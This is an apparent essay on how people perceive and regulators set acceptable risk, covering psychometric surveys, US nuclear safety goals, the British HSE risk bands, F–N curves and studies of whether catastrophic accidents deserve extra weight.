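The two samples ranked the 30 items in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit. Two similar factors, dread and unfamiliarity, emerged again. Dread explained more of the variation than before, and catastrophic potential clearly belonged to it, with a loading of 0.85, compared with −0.18 on unfamiliarity.

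In 1978, participants wanted larger safety improvements in the activities they considered riskier and accepted more risk from the more beneficial ones, but neither relationship was statistically significant in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber still conclude that perceived risks and benefits jointly determine whether people accept a risk. Their data support the role of perceived risk but not that of benefit, since adding benefit to the two factors did not improve the prediction of acceptable risk.

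They also found people much more content with present risks, and thought the most likely reason was that many of the activities had become safer. The share of Americans who smoked, for example, had fallen from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011, and the firearm death rate had dropped by about a third from its 1975 peak. But the original researchers had described the League as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group", so its members may have had stricter standards. Because the two samples were small and drawn from different kinds of people, we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

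People had become more familiar with nuclear power but still saw it as potentially catastrophic. It had been an outlier on unfamiliarity and now ranked tenth of the 30 items, yet it scored 5.97 out of 7 on the scale for killing many people at once. Fox-Glassman and Weber attributed a small fall on that scale to the time that had passed since disasters such as Chernobyl. This explanation is not very convincing, because the Fukushima reactor accident had happened only two years before they collected the survey answers.

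### Small samples, averages and wording

Neither sample represents the American public. Democrats made up 52% of the 2013 participants, against 31% of the country. The Active Club's ranking of nuclear power shows that results can differ a good deal between groups even within one town. The evidence for the effect of dread is stronger because it doesn't come from these samples alone. Cole and Withey mention a major Dutch study of people living around Rotterdam, whose preliminary results also showed that qualitative characteristics strongly affected how people perceived risks. No comparable evidence supports the figures participants gave for how many times safer each activity should be.

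The averages can also hide sharp disagreement. The geometric mean would be about 2.5 if everyone wanted nuclear power to be 2.5 times safer, or if 60% of people were satisfied and 40% wanted it ten times safer. Making it 2.5 times safer would satisfy everyone in the first case, but in the second it would be unnecessary for most people and inadequate for the rest.

Averaging people's answers may have produced the finding that risk and benefit were unrelated. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Tiemann and Tiemann, who looked for patterns among individuals and found four. People in one group saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial, and others as low in both. A "polarized" group saw highly beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless. In a sample containing both groups, the two patterns could cancel out, leaving an average that fit neither group.

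Answers about risk also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980, one group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who catch influenza die. Their average answer was 393. The researchers told a second group that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or six per 100,000. The first group's death rate was more than 60 times the second's, although both questions asked for the same information.

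The way a risk is presented can also change how acceptable it seems. A car trip in the United States carried about a one-in-3.5-million chance of a fatal accident, so small that a seat belt hardly seems worth wearing. Over 50 years and some 40,000 trips, that adds up to about a 1% chance of being killed, and the chance of a disabling injury is one in three. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip. In a survey on reactor accidents, the answers could likewise depend on whether the risk was given per year or over the life of the plant.

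Another problem with the 1978 questionnaire is that it asked people whether more safety would be worth the cost without telling them the cost. Most people would probably agree to make a reactor 2.5 times safer if it added a dollar a year to each household's bill, but at $1,000 a year, many would decide that the existing reactor was safe enough. Each participant had to imagine a price, and nobody knows what prices they imagined.

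### Accepting an option

Better questionnaires could tell people the cost, but Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Derby and Keeney had a more basic objection to looking for an acceptable level of risk. In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, they argued that people accept options, not risks, and Fischhoff repeated the argument in 1994. What people will accept therefore depends on the alternatives as well as the benefits.

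Suppose a town must choose between going without electricity and getting it from a plant that exposes each resident to a yearly risk of death of ten in a million. It chooses the plant. A year later, someone offers the same electricity at the same price with a risk of one in a million, and the town switches. The first plant's risk hasn't changed, but it is no longer acceptable because the town has a safer option at the same price. If a third plant had a risk of 20 in a million but supplied electricity for free, the town might prefer that one. Someone looking for the town's acceptable-risk threshold would get a different number each time, even though the residents' values had not changed.

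Fischhoff observed that individual drivers make similar choices. The same person may take a greater risk to overtake a slow car, and on another night wait until well after the bars have closed to drive home.

Regulators may need a numerical safety standard anyway, and Fischhoff explained why they want one. It gives designers a target. An agency can settle the ethical and political argument once, when it sets the standard, and then leave its technical staff to check whether each plant complies. The public can see whether the agency is protecting them without studying reactor engineering. Without a numerical standard, every licence could reopen the debate about what safety is worth, which might favour companies with good lawyers over the people living next to their plants.

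The law can also require regulators to treat a risk separately from its benefits. In a case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, a US court barred the Environmental Protection Agency from considering cost or feasibility when it set an acceptable level of risk. But a presidential order required cost-benefit analyses of major federal regulations, so the agency had to analyse costs that it could not consider when deciding what risk was acceptable. Cole and Withey doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold. They argued that the public could challenge formal analyses and that social scientists had not collected data that could justify any particular figure.

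The two positions are easier to reconcile when one number covers a group of similar decisions. A country that builds 50 reactors for the same purpose, with much the same alternatives each time, can reasonably decide once how safe they must be. But that limit would be a poor guide for a vaccine or a chemical plant, and even for reactors the government would have to revise it if a much safer source of electricity became available at the same price.

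## Regulators write thresholds into rules, 1967–2001

Early regulators licensed nuclear reactors without putting a figure on the risk they were accepting, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left the Atomic Energy Commission to define it. The Commission's engineers could not yet calculate the probability of an accident, so they made pessimistic assumptions about certain accidents and checked that the plant could withstand them. The NRC took over as regulator in 1974.

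### Farmer's line and the first calculations

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactor accidents by both their size and their frequency. Designers had been dividing accidents into credible ones, which a reactor had to survive, and incredible ones, which they ignored. Farmer drew a graph that plotted how often a release of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland, might happen against the size of the release. A line separated acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. Its slope was −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare.

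To use such a line, engineers needed frequencies for accidents that had never happened. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 supplied a method of tracing each possible failure through the plant step by step and multiplying the probabilities along the way. In a simplified example that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later gave, the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the system that should then shut the reactor down fails once in 100,000 attempts. The chance of both failures is therefore one in 10 million a year.

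Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if they share an electricity supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail about once in 900. For this reason, HSE's inspectors might ask for one electric pump and one driven by steam.

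In 1973 the staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed that a serious accident should have a probability below one in a million per reactor-year. They counted an accident as serious if someone could receive more radiation than the rules for siting reactors allowed. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed the same number but defined a serious accident as one with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. The second threshold was much laxer because it covered only much worse accidents.

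### The American safety goals

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. The advisory committee produced a trial set of goals in October 1980.

The committee based one of its limits on deaths from coal power. Pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large power station. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than ten delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and aim for fewer than two. It also proposed a mild form of catastrophe aversion that raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power 1.2, so an accident that caused 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000.

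The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry trade body, suggested keeping the most exposed person's yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000. Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, suggested an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, about the level of risk people normally accept in daily life. But he thought that owners, to protect their investment, would often demand more safety than the public did.

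Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, offered alternative limits on the harm from accidents expected once in 10,000 reactor-years. A "balanced" policy would allow such an accident to cause 100 eventual cancer deaths, and an "emphasized" policy would allow 0.1. The thousandfold difference depended entirely on how strict society wanted to be, so engineering calculations could not determine which limit was right.

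The NRC held two workshops in 1981, issued draft goals for public comment in 1982, tried out a revised version from 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986. The policy's general aim was that nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and the NRC translated this into two numerical objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the surrounding population, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

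When the NRC was drafting the goals, about five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. One-thousandth of those rates is one in two million a year for prompt death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

The NRC chose 0.1% to put a number on the word "significant", and a stronger justification is hard to find. Many industry commenters preferred 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk. Oddly, because the limit is tied to existing death rates, a country's reactors could become more dangerous and still meet the goal if its roads became twice as deadly.

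The objectives also set no limit on total deaths. At a risk of one in 500,000 a year, a plant with 10,000 people nearby would cause one cancer death every 50 years on average, while a plant with a million people nearby would cause two every year. Both would meet the objective. The numerical guidelines that the NRC proposed in 1982 did not include the advisory committee's extra weight for large accidents.

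Because estimates of deaths were so uncertain, the 1982 draft included a simpler guideline that the probability of a large-scale core melt should normally be below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that limit, 100 reactors would have about one core melt a century.

The draft would also have had the NRC weigh the cost of further improvements against the radiation exposure they would prevent, even at plants that already met the goals. The 1983 version dropped this, so once a plant met all the objectives, the NRC could stop asking for improvements without further cost-benefit analysis.

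### Three British bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive divided risks into three bands in its 1988 document on nuclear power stations and kept them in the 1992 revision. A risk above the upper limit is intolerable in any ordinary circumstances. A risk below the lower limit is "broadly acceptable", and regulators need not seek improvements. If a risk falls between the two limits, the operator must still make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

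| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public, from any large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than the limit for workers |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public, from new nuclear stations | Proposed after a public inquiry, and achievable |
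| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below this level | About the same as the risk of electrocution at home |

In the middle band, an operator has to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a valve would halve the yearly risk of death to each of 2,000 neighbours from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000, preventing one death every 20 years on average. If a regulator valued preventing a death at £1 million, a valve that cost £2 million and lasted 20 years would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE could still insist on it, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be *grossly* disproportionate. The closer a risk is to the upper limit, the more HSE expects the operator to spend.

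The limit for workers is a revealed preference of the kind Starr had sought. HSE looked at death rates in risky jobs such as coal-face work and roofing, and took the highest rate that a substantial group of workers put up with. It made exceptions for fishermen, divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, some of whom ran greater risks. The old objection to Starr also applies here, since some miners may have no other job available.

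HSE gave even less support for the limit for the public. It wrote that "it seems clear" this limit should be at least ten times stricter than the workers' limit, because neighbours have no choice about their exposure and some are especially vulnerable. Those reasons don't explain why HSE chose ten rather than five or 50, though the resulting limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at the workers' limit faces about 44 times the hourly risk of someone who lives at the public's limit all year, whereas Starr had put the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks at about 1,000.

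The 1-in-a-million level is the one most likely to reflect how people behave. HSE argued that a risk of this size "does not worry us or cause us to alter our ordinary behaviour", provided that it brings some benefit and someone is taking proper precautions. Few people would pay an electrician to reduce their chance of electrocution below 1 in a million, though this may be because they don't know the figure.

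The British limit for the public is the highest risk that HSE would tolerate, whereas the two American objectives are goals for a plant, so it is misleading to compare them directly and conclude that the British limit is about 40 times as lax as the American objectives added together. HSE estimated that most people living near a modern nuclear station faced a risk of about one in a million a year, which is a little below the combined American objectives.

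### Drawing an F–N curve

HSE's bands cover the risk to one person. To limit accidents that kill many people at once, regulators use an F–N curve. Suppose a chemical site could have three kinds of accident: one that kills four people, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000; one that kills 40, with a chance of 1 in 2,000; and one that kills 400, with a chance of 1 in 100,000. Adding the frequencies, starting with the worst accident and ending with the least severe, gives a curve of how often accidents kill at least a given number of people.

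| *N* (deaths) | Accidents that kill at least *N* | *F* (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | All three | 1 in 660 |
| 5 to 40 | The two larger ones | 1 in 1,960 |
| 41 to 400 | Only the largest | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 400 | None | 0 |

A regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and a site passes if its whole curve lies below the limit.

The British limit started with Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. HSE had studied it in detail and required improvements, and calculated that these left a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. A later study of dangerous goods in ports and on roads and railways treated the risk at Canvey as just tolerable, and set the limit at a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident with 500 deaths. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set a stricter criterion for a single major industrial site: an accident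 that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The earlier limit would have allowed such accidents about once in 500 years.

The 2001 criterion is a single point, so it doesn't cover accidents that kill fewer than 50 people. The chemical site above passes easily because its yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is 1 in 100,000, even though it has a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 40.

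Drawing a line through the point sets limits for accidents of other sizes. The ports study used a slope of −1, so accidents ten times as large must be ten times as rare. A line with that slope through the 2001 criterion gives a limit of *F* = 0.01/*N*. The site now fails at 40 deaths, where the limit is 1 in 4,000. The Dutch government chose a slope of −2 for hazardous sites in the late 1980s, with a limit of *F* = 0.001/*N*² for accidents that kill ten or more.

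| Deaths | British criterion extended at slope −1 | Dutch criterion, slope −2 | How much stricter the Dutch limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 100 times |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 times |

The slope determines how much large accidents count. At a site whose curve follows the British line exactly, accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people cause as many deaths in an average year as accidents that kill 10 to 100. At a site on the Dutch line, the larger accidents cause a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones. The Dutch slope therefore builds in catastrophe aversion, while the ports study deliberately made no such adjustment. Psychologists later tested whether people judge accidents this way. Neither government drew its line with human extinction in mind.

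The Dutch limit for 1,000 deaths is also very hard to check. There is no billion-year record of chemical plant accidents to test it against, so a site can show that it meets the limit only through calculations like those in the Reactor Safety Study, which have large margins of error.

Both criteria apply to one site at a time, so a country with 1,000 sites on the British line could expect an accident that killed 100 or more people once every ten years. HSE had tried to limit the combined risk from reactors. In 1988 it concluded that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from all the modern reactors in a British programme together, would be just tolerable. For 20 reactors, that meant one in 200,000 years each. By 1992 HSE had given up on limiting the total, because the government would approve future stations one by one and HSE could not know how risky their designs would be.

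### One in a billion flight-hours

Aviation regulators derived a much smaller number from accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they set a target of at most one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. Nobody could check a design against that target without analysing all its systems together, so engineers arbitrarily assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an aircraft. They gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion per flight-hour.

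The limit that Koessler and colleagues cite from the US aviation rules applies to each catastrophic failure separately, so a whole aircraft can have a risk of about 1 in 10 million per hour and still comply. Someone who flew 100 hours a year would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of dying in a crash caused by a system failure, the same as HSE's benchmark for a new nuclear station. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would lose about five aircraft each year.

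The aviation limit is the same for an aircraft carrying 20 people as for one carrying 500, so it has no equivalent of an F–N slope. It reflects public preferences only indirectly. Regulators started from the existing accident rate, and passengers had kept buying tickets at that rate.

### How far the public had a say

In his Sizewell B report, Layfield asked for public opinion to count. HSE then published its reasoning in plain language and invited comments. By July 1988, 24 organisations and individuals had responded, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1988). Psychologists had been asking people about acceptable risk for ten years, but HSE based its limits on accident statistics and its own judgment. It acknowledged that people might dread radiation more than other hazards, yet set the same upper limit for "any large industrial plant in any industry".

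The limits also came too late to help decide whether to build Sizewell B, which the government approved in 1987, a year before HSE published them. HSE's nuclear inspectors had used written safety principles since 1979. According to HSE's later account, Layfield found that these differed from the criteria of the electricity board that wanted to build the station. A reactor that just met the original principles would have exposed the person at greatest risk to about a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a fatal cancer from accidents, before any allowance for failures that were hard to predict. The published limit was 100 times as high, so it can't have forced many changes.

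A later inquiry had more effect. Michael Barnes, the barrister who examined plans for another nuclear station at Hinkley Point, proposed limiting the risk to the public to 1 in 100,000. HSE refused to apply this limit to every industry but adopted it for new nuclear stations, partly because designers could meet it. This suggests that the limit reflected what engineers could achieve at least as much as what the public wanted.

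In the United States, the 1981 workshops included public interest groups and universities as well as industry, and the NRC revised its draft after public comment. This process was more open than the British one, but most participants were specialists or representatives of organized groups. Fischhoff warned in his 1994 article that experts cannot claim to know what the public wants, partly because they disagree about it.

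Newspaper readers could also mistake the estimated risk for the maximum that HSE would tolerate. The Independent's report on HSE's 1992 revision, *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, gave the estimate in its headline and the maximum, which was 100 times as high, in the text.

### Did the numbers decide anything?

The Health and Safety Executive advised against new homes near chemical sites wherever a resident would have more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose, meaning one that could kill a vulnerable person. It had assessed more than 5,000 planning cases in 15 years. To allow for crowds, it treated a shop with 100 customers at busy times like ten houses, so it could advise against a supermarket even though each shopper's risk was tiny.

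Numerical targets also influenced reactor designs. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety documents for a reactor it proposed to build in Britain, adopts design objectives that match HSE's broadly acceptable level. At the design stage, engineers can still change a pump or add a backup to meet a target. When a regulator has to decide on a finished plant, the owner has already spent the money and will argue over the risk estimate instead.

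The estimates are open to dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American group critical of the nuclear industry, cites Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After recalculations, it was only twice as likely. HSE thought that human error and other factors left out of the calculations could raise the chance of a large release by up to a factor of ten, which is also the ratio between its upper limit for the public and its benchmark for new stations.

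HSE was also reluctant to enforce limits on societal risk. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which advises on sites with major accident hazards, quotes legal guidance that judgments of gross disproportion should consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says that HSE's policy is not to enforce risk reduction where the risk is purely societal. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones might wait until old plant needed replacing. So in practice, the limits on one person's risk had more force than the F–N criterion.

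The American goals have less legal force than either. The NRC says that its policy statement is not a regulation, but that it influenced decisions about whether to require safety improvements at existing plants. From the start, the agency meant the numbers to support professional judgment rather than replace it.

Most of these thresholds are still in use. The NRC has kept its safety goals, and aircraft designers still work to one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over HSE's nuclear work, restated the 1-in-10,000 and 1-in-a-million levels in 2020. The Dutch line has weakened the most. Authorities came to treat it as a guide they could exceed if they gave reasons, and the planning law in force since 2024 relies mainly on mapped zones around hazardous sites.

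The British system may change soon. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's report to the prime minister, lists risk aversion among the main causes of high costs and delays in nuclear projects. The taskforce wants the government, instead of the regulators, to define what risk is tolerable. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it also proposed that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level should normally count as low enough. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that it also recommended replacing the test of gross disproportion with one of proportion, which would remove the deliberate tilt towards safety in the middle band. The operator in the valve example could then probably refuse to pay £2 million to prevent one death. The government is adopting all the recommendations. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear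 Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

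## Whether many deaths at once count for more, 1980–2019

The British and Dutch F–N lines reflect different assumptions about whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. From 1980, decision theorists worked out what each answer implies, and psychologists and economists asked people to choose between the two.

### Raising deaths to a power

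A common model sets the social harm of an accident that kills *N* people at *N*^*a*. Multiplying this harm by the accident's yearly frequency gives the expected harm per year. For large and small accidents to have the same expected harm, their frequency must be inversely proportional to *N*^*a*.

If *a* is 1, only the expected number of deaths matters. If *a* is above 1, the formula expresses catastrophe aversion. If *a* is below 1, the formula expresses a preference for one large accident over the same number of separate deaths, which *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) calls catastrophe acceptance.

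Suppose a country would tolerate one accident a year from some technology if it killed only one person. A thousand accidents that each kill one person have a social cost of 1,000 whatever the value of *a*, but the social cost of one accident that kills 1,000 people depends heavily on *a*.

| Value of *a* | Social cost of one accident that kills 1,000 | How often the country would tolerate it | Average deaths a year at that frequency |
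|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | Once in 32 years | 32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | Once in 1,000 years | 1 |
| 1.2 | About 4,000 | Once in 4,000 years | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 million | Once in a million years | 0.001 |

At *a* = 2, the country would accept one death a year if people died one at a time, but an average of only one death every thousand years if they died a thousand at a time. The American advisory committee proposed 1.2, which looks mild by comparison.

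### Equal risks and shared deaths

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with wanting people to share risks equally.

Sharing a risk equally can make the worst outcome more likely, even if the expected number of deaths stays the same. Suppose Ann and Ben live near a plant, and their yearly risks of being killed by it are independent. Ann's risk is 3% and Ben's is 1%, so the chance that both die in the same year is 3 in 10,000. If the owner moves the dangerous equipment so that each has a risk of 2%, the chance that both die rises to 4 in 10,000. The chance that neither dies also rises by 1 in 10,000, and the chance of exactly one death falls by 2 in 10,000.

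With risks *p* and *q*, the expected social cost is *p* + *q* + (2^*a* − 2)*pq*. If *a* is above 1, the last term raises the cost, and for a given total risk it raises it most when *p* and *q* are equal. A planner using this formula would therefore want Ann to bear the whole 4% and Ben none of it. Keeney proved that any utility function based only on the number of deaths must be risk prone if it ranks equal risks above unequal ones, meaning that it ranks a gamble on the number of deaths above a certain loss equal to the gamble's average.

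Keeney's proof depends on the risks being independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich considered this a serious limitation for real catastrophes. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben dies, each has the same 50% risk but they never die together, so equality and catastrophe avoidance are compatible. Industrial accidents rarely work like this, since a cloud of poison that reaches Ann's house will probably reach Ben's too. As Rheinberger and Treich explain, equality and catastrophe avoidance still conflict if shifting risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one doesn't make their risks less correlated.

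People may also care about how equally the harm from an accident is shared. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they all take different planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a three-quarters chance that all live and a one-quarter chance that all die. Each person's risk is the same either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together. The US President and Vice President, however, travel separately so that a single crash cannot kill both. Dying together spares a family bereavement but could leave a government without a leader, so one value of *a* seems unlikely to be right for both.

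### What people chose

In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. According to Rheinberger and Treich, participants rated how much they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed. Rheinberger and Treich report that 67% thought the separate deaths were worse, though someone who considered the two equally bad would presumably also have disagreed. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to reduce large accidents.

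Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff got a similar result in 1984. They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that killed one person or of accidents that killed 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut the expected death toll by 10%.

Training in risk management doesn't seem to produce catastrophe aversion either. *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities* (2006), by Abrahamsson and Johansson, studied 87 people in Sweden who knew about risk and crisis management from their work or education. Each participant compared pairs of gambles, adjusting one number in each pair until the gambles seemed equally bad, then using that number in the next pair. This produced a series of death tolls separated by steps the participant considered equally bad. For example, someone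 might consider the steps from 0 to 100 deaths, from 100 to 250, and from 250 to 480 equally bad. The steps get wider, so each further death adds less to the harm, and *a* is below 1. Most participants had preferences of this kind over a range of 0 to 1,000 deaths.

Rheinberger's 2010 study of road accidents estimated *a* at 0.84. At that value, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 330 separate deaths. But the study's scenarios involved only one to six deaths a year, so the estimate is weak evidence about accidents that kill hundreds.

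Hubert, Barny and Moatti found the opposite in 1991, in a study of 22 senior French public administrators. They asked what chance of an accident killing 100 people, or 1,000, would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of one killing ten. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Someone with an *a* of 2 would answer 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The administrators' answers implied strong catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich warn that these officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of other constraints on their decisions.

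Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's 1982 note *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* also found that most participants were catastrophe averse. Of the 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 to an independent 1-in-100 risk of death for each member. Both options have an expected toll of one death, but the independent risks carry a 26% chance of two or more. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question in 1988, however, 42 of their 53 participants chose the independent risks.

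Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this type. They classify 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, three as showing aversion and three as mixed. The studies differ too much for this count to settle the question.

Some of these experiments may have measured a concern for fairness. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders threatened by a disease and a limited supply of serum. If everyone got the same dose, each would have a 10% risk of death. If only the 50 northerners got serum, their risk would be 5% and the southerners' would be 15%. Both options had an expected toll of ten deaths, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.0 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small to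 notice. The participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly.

Wording can even reverse people's preferences. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save exactly 200 people, while the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% preferred the certain option, but 78% preferred the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths. In 2001 Druckman mentioned both the lives saved and the deaths, and 43% chose the certain option.

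All these choices were hypothetical, and few people have practice making decisions about strangers' deaths. Most of the studies also used scenarios with fewer than 1,000 deaths.

### Accidents as warnings

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued against using any function of the number of deaths to model an accident's effect on society, instead of proposing a lower value of *a* to fit their results. One of their reasons was that accidents are signals of future trouble.

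Suppose engineers think a new type of chemical plant has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Then a small leak kills one worker and reveals a fault that raises their estimate to 1 in 100. The expected toll from a large accident rises from 0.1 deaths a year to 10. The leak deserves far more attention than a fall from a ladder that also killed one worker, but *N*^*a* is the same for both accidents.

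The formula also gives no weight to an accident that kills nobody. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it showed people that a serious reactor accident could happen in practice, and it helped push the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set safety goals.

This makes it hard to infer catastrophe aversion from public reactions. When a plane crash gets more attention than a week of road deaths, it may be because people care more about deaths that happen together, or because they want to know whether other planes have the same defect. The second reason is about the probability of further deaths, not how bad each death is. In most of the experiments, researchers stated the probabilities, so participants had no reason to treat an accident as evidence about future risk.

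### Why official rules are stricter

Regulators nevertheless seem to have relied on public reactions. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public appeared to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total. Nuclear engineers argued similarly in the 1970s that society seemed to tolerate everyday hazards but worried about possible catastrophes. Like Starr's curves, this argument is based on society's behaviour as evidence of a preference, without ruling out other explanations.

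The type of hazard is one such explanation. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion in 2006 when they asked people about nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths, while Rheinberger found catastrophe acceptance when he asked about roads. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that the difference comes from dread and lack of control. Regulators wrote F–N criteria for chemical sites and other industrial hazards, which have more in common with reactors than with roads, so the public might support catastrophe aversion for these hazards even if they rejected it for traffic.

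Officials may also worry more about being blamed for large accidents. A minister can more easily stay in office after hundreds of separate road deaths in a year than after one explosion that kills hundreds. But the public doesn't necessarily assign blame this way. Participants in Rheinberger's study said that the authorities should answer for repeated small accidents, and tended to excuse rare large ones as chance events.

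Officials don't all share the French administrators' views either. Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell surveyed Swedish administrators and members of the public about safety in 2012. The public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths. About 40% of the administrators preferred to prevent large accidents, another 40% small ones, and the rest had no preference. The strictness of official rules therefore probably depends more on the hazards they cover and on officials' responsibilities than on any general difference between officials' values and the public's.

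### Should policy give large accidents extra weight?

Giving extra weight to deaths that happen together can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a safety agency can afford to prevent either 200 separate deaths or one accident that would kill 100 people. With an *a* of 1.2, the accident counts as much as about 251 separate deaths. The agency would therefore prevent the accident, and 100 more people would die than if it had prevented the separate deaths.

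*The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) quotes Lichtenstein and colleagues, who thought that public decision makers had a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible. The economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi also wanted policy to aim to save the most lives. A woman who dies alone in a car loses as much as one who dies in a crowded train, and her family might reasonably object to a rule that valued her less.

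People at risk do not necessarily want deaths in a shared disaster to count for more. Linnerooth-Buyer explains that people who cared only about their own survival would pay the same to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death whether it came from one shared disaster or from separate accidents. Standard cost-benefit analysis adds up what they would pay, so it gives no extra weight to the disaster.

People often care about more than their own survival. Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes an aversion to large death tolls from an aversion to having one event decide the fate of a whole group whose members have little control. She thinks the second may be easier to defend ethically, because it doesn't require us to value a life more when others die at the same time. The second aversion could still justify stricter rules for a chemical plant than for driving, even if both killed the same number of people.

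The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for giving catastrophes extra weight because of the size of the loss. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die with the certain death of 200. The expected toll is the same, but in his view losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He worries that governments would give the unlikely catastrophe the lowest priority.

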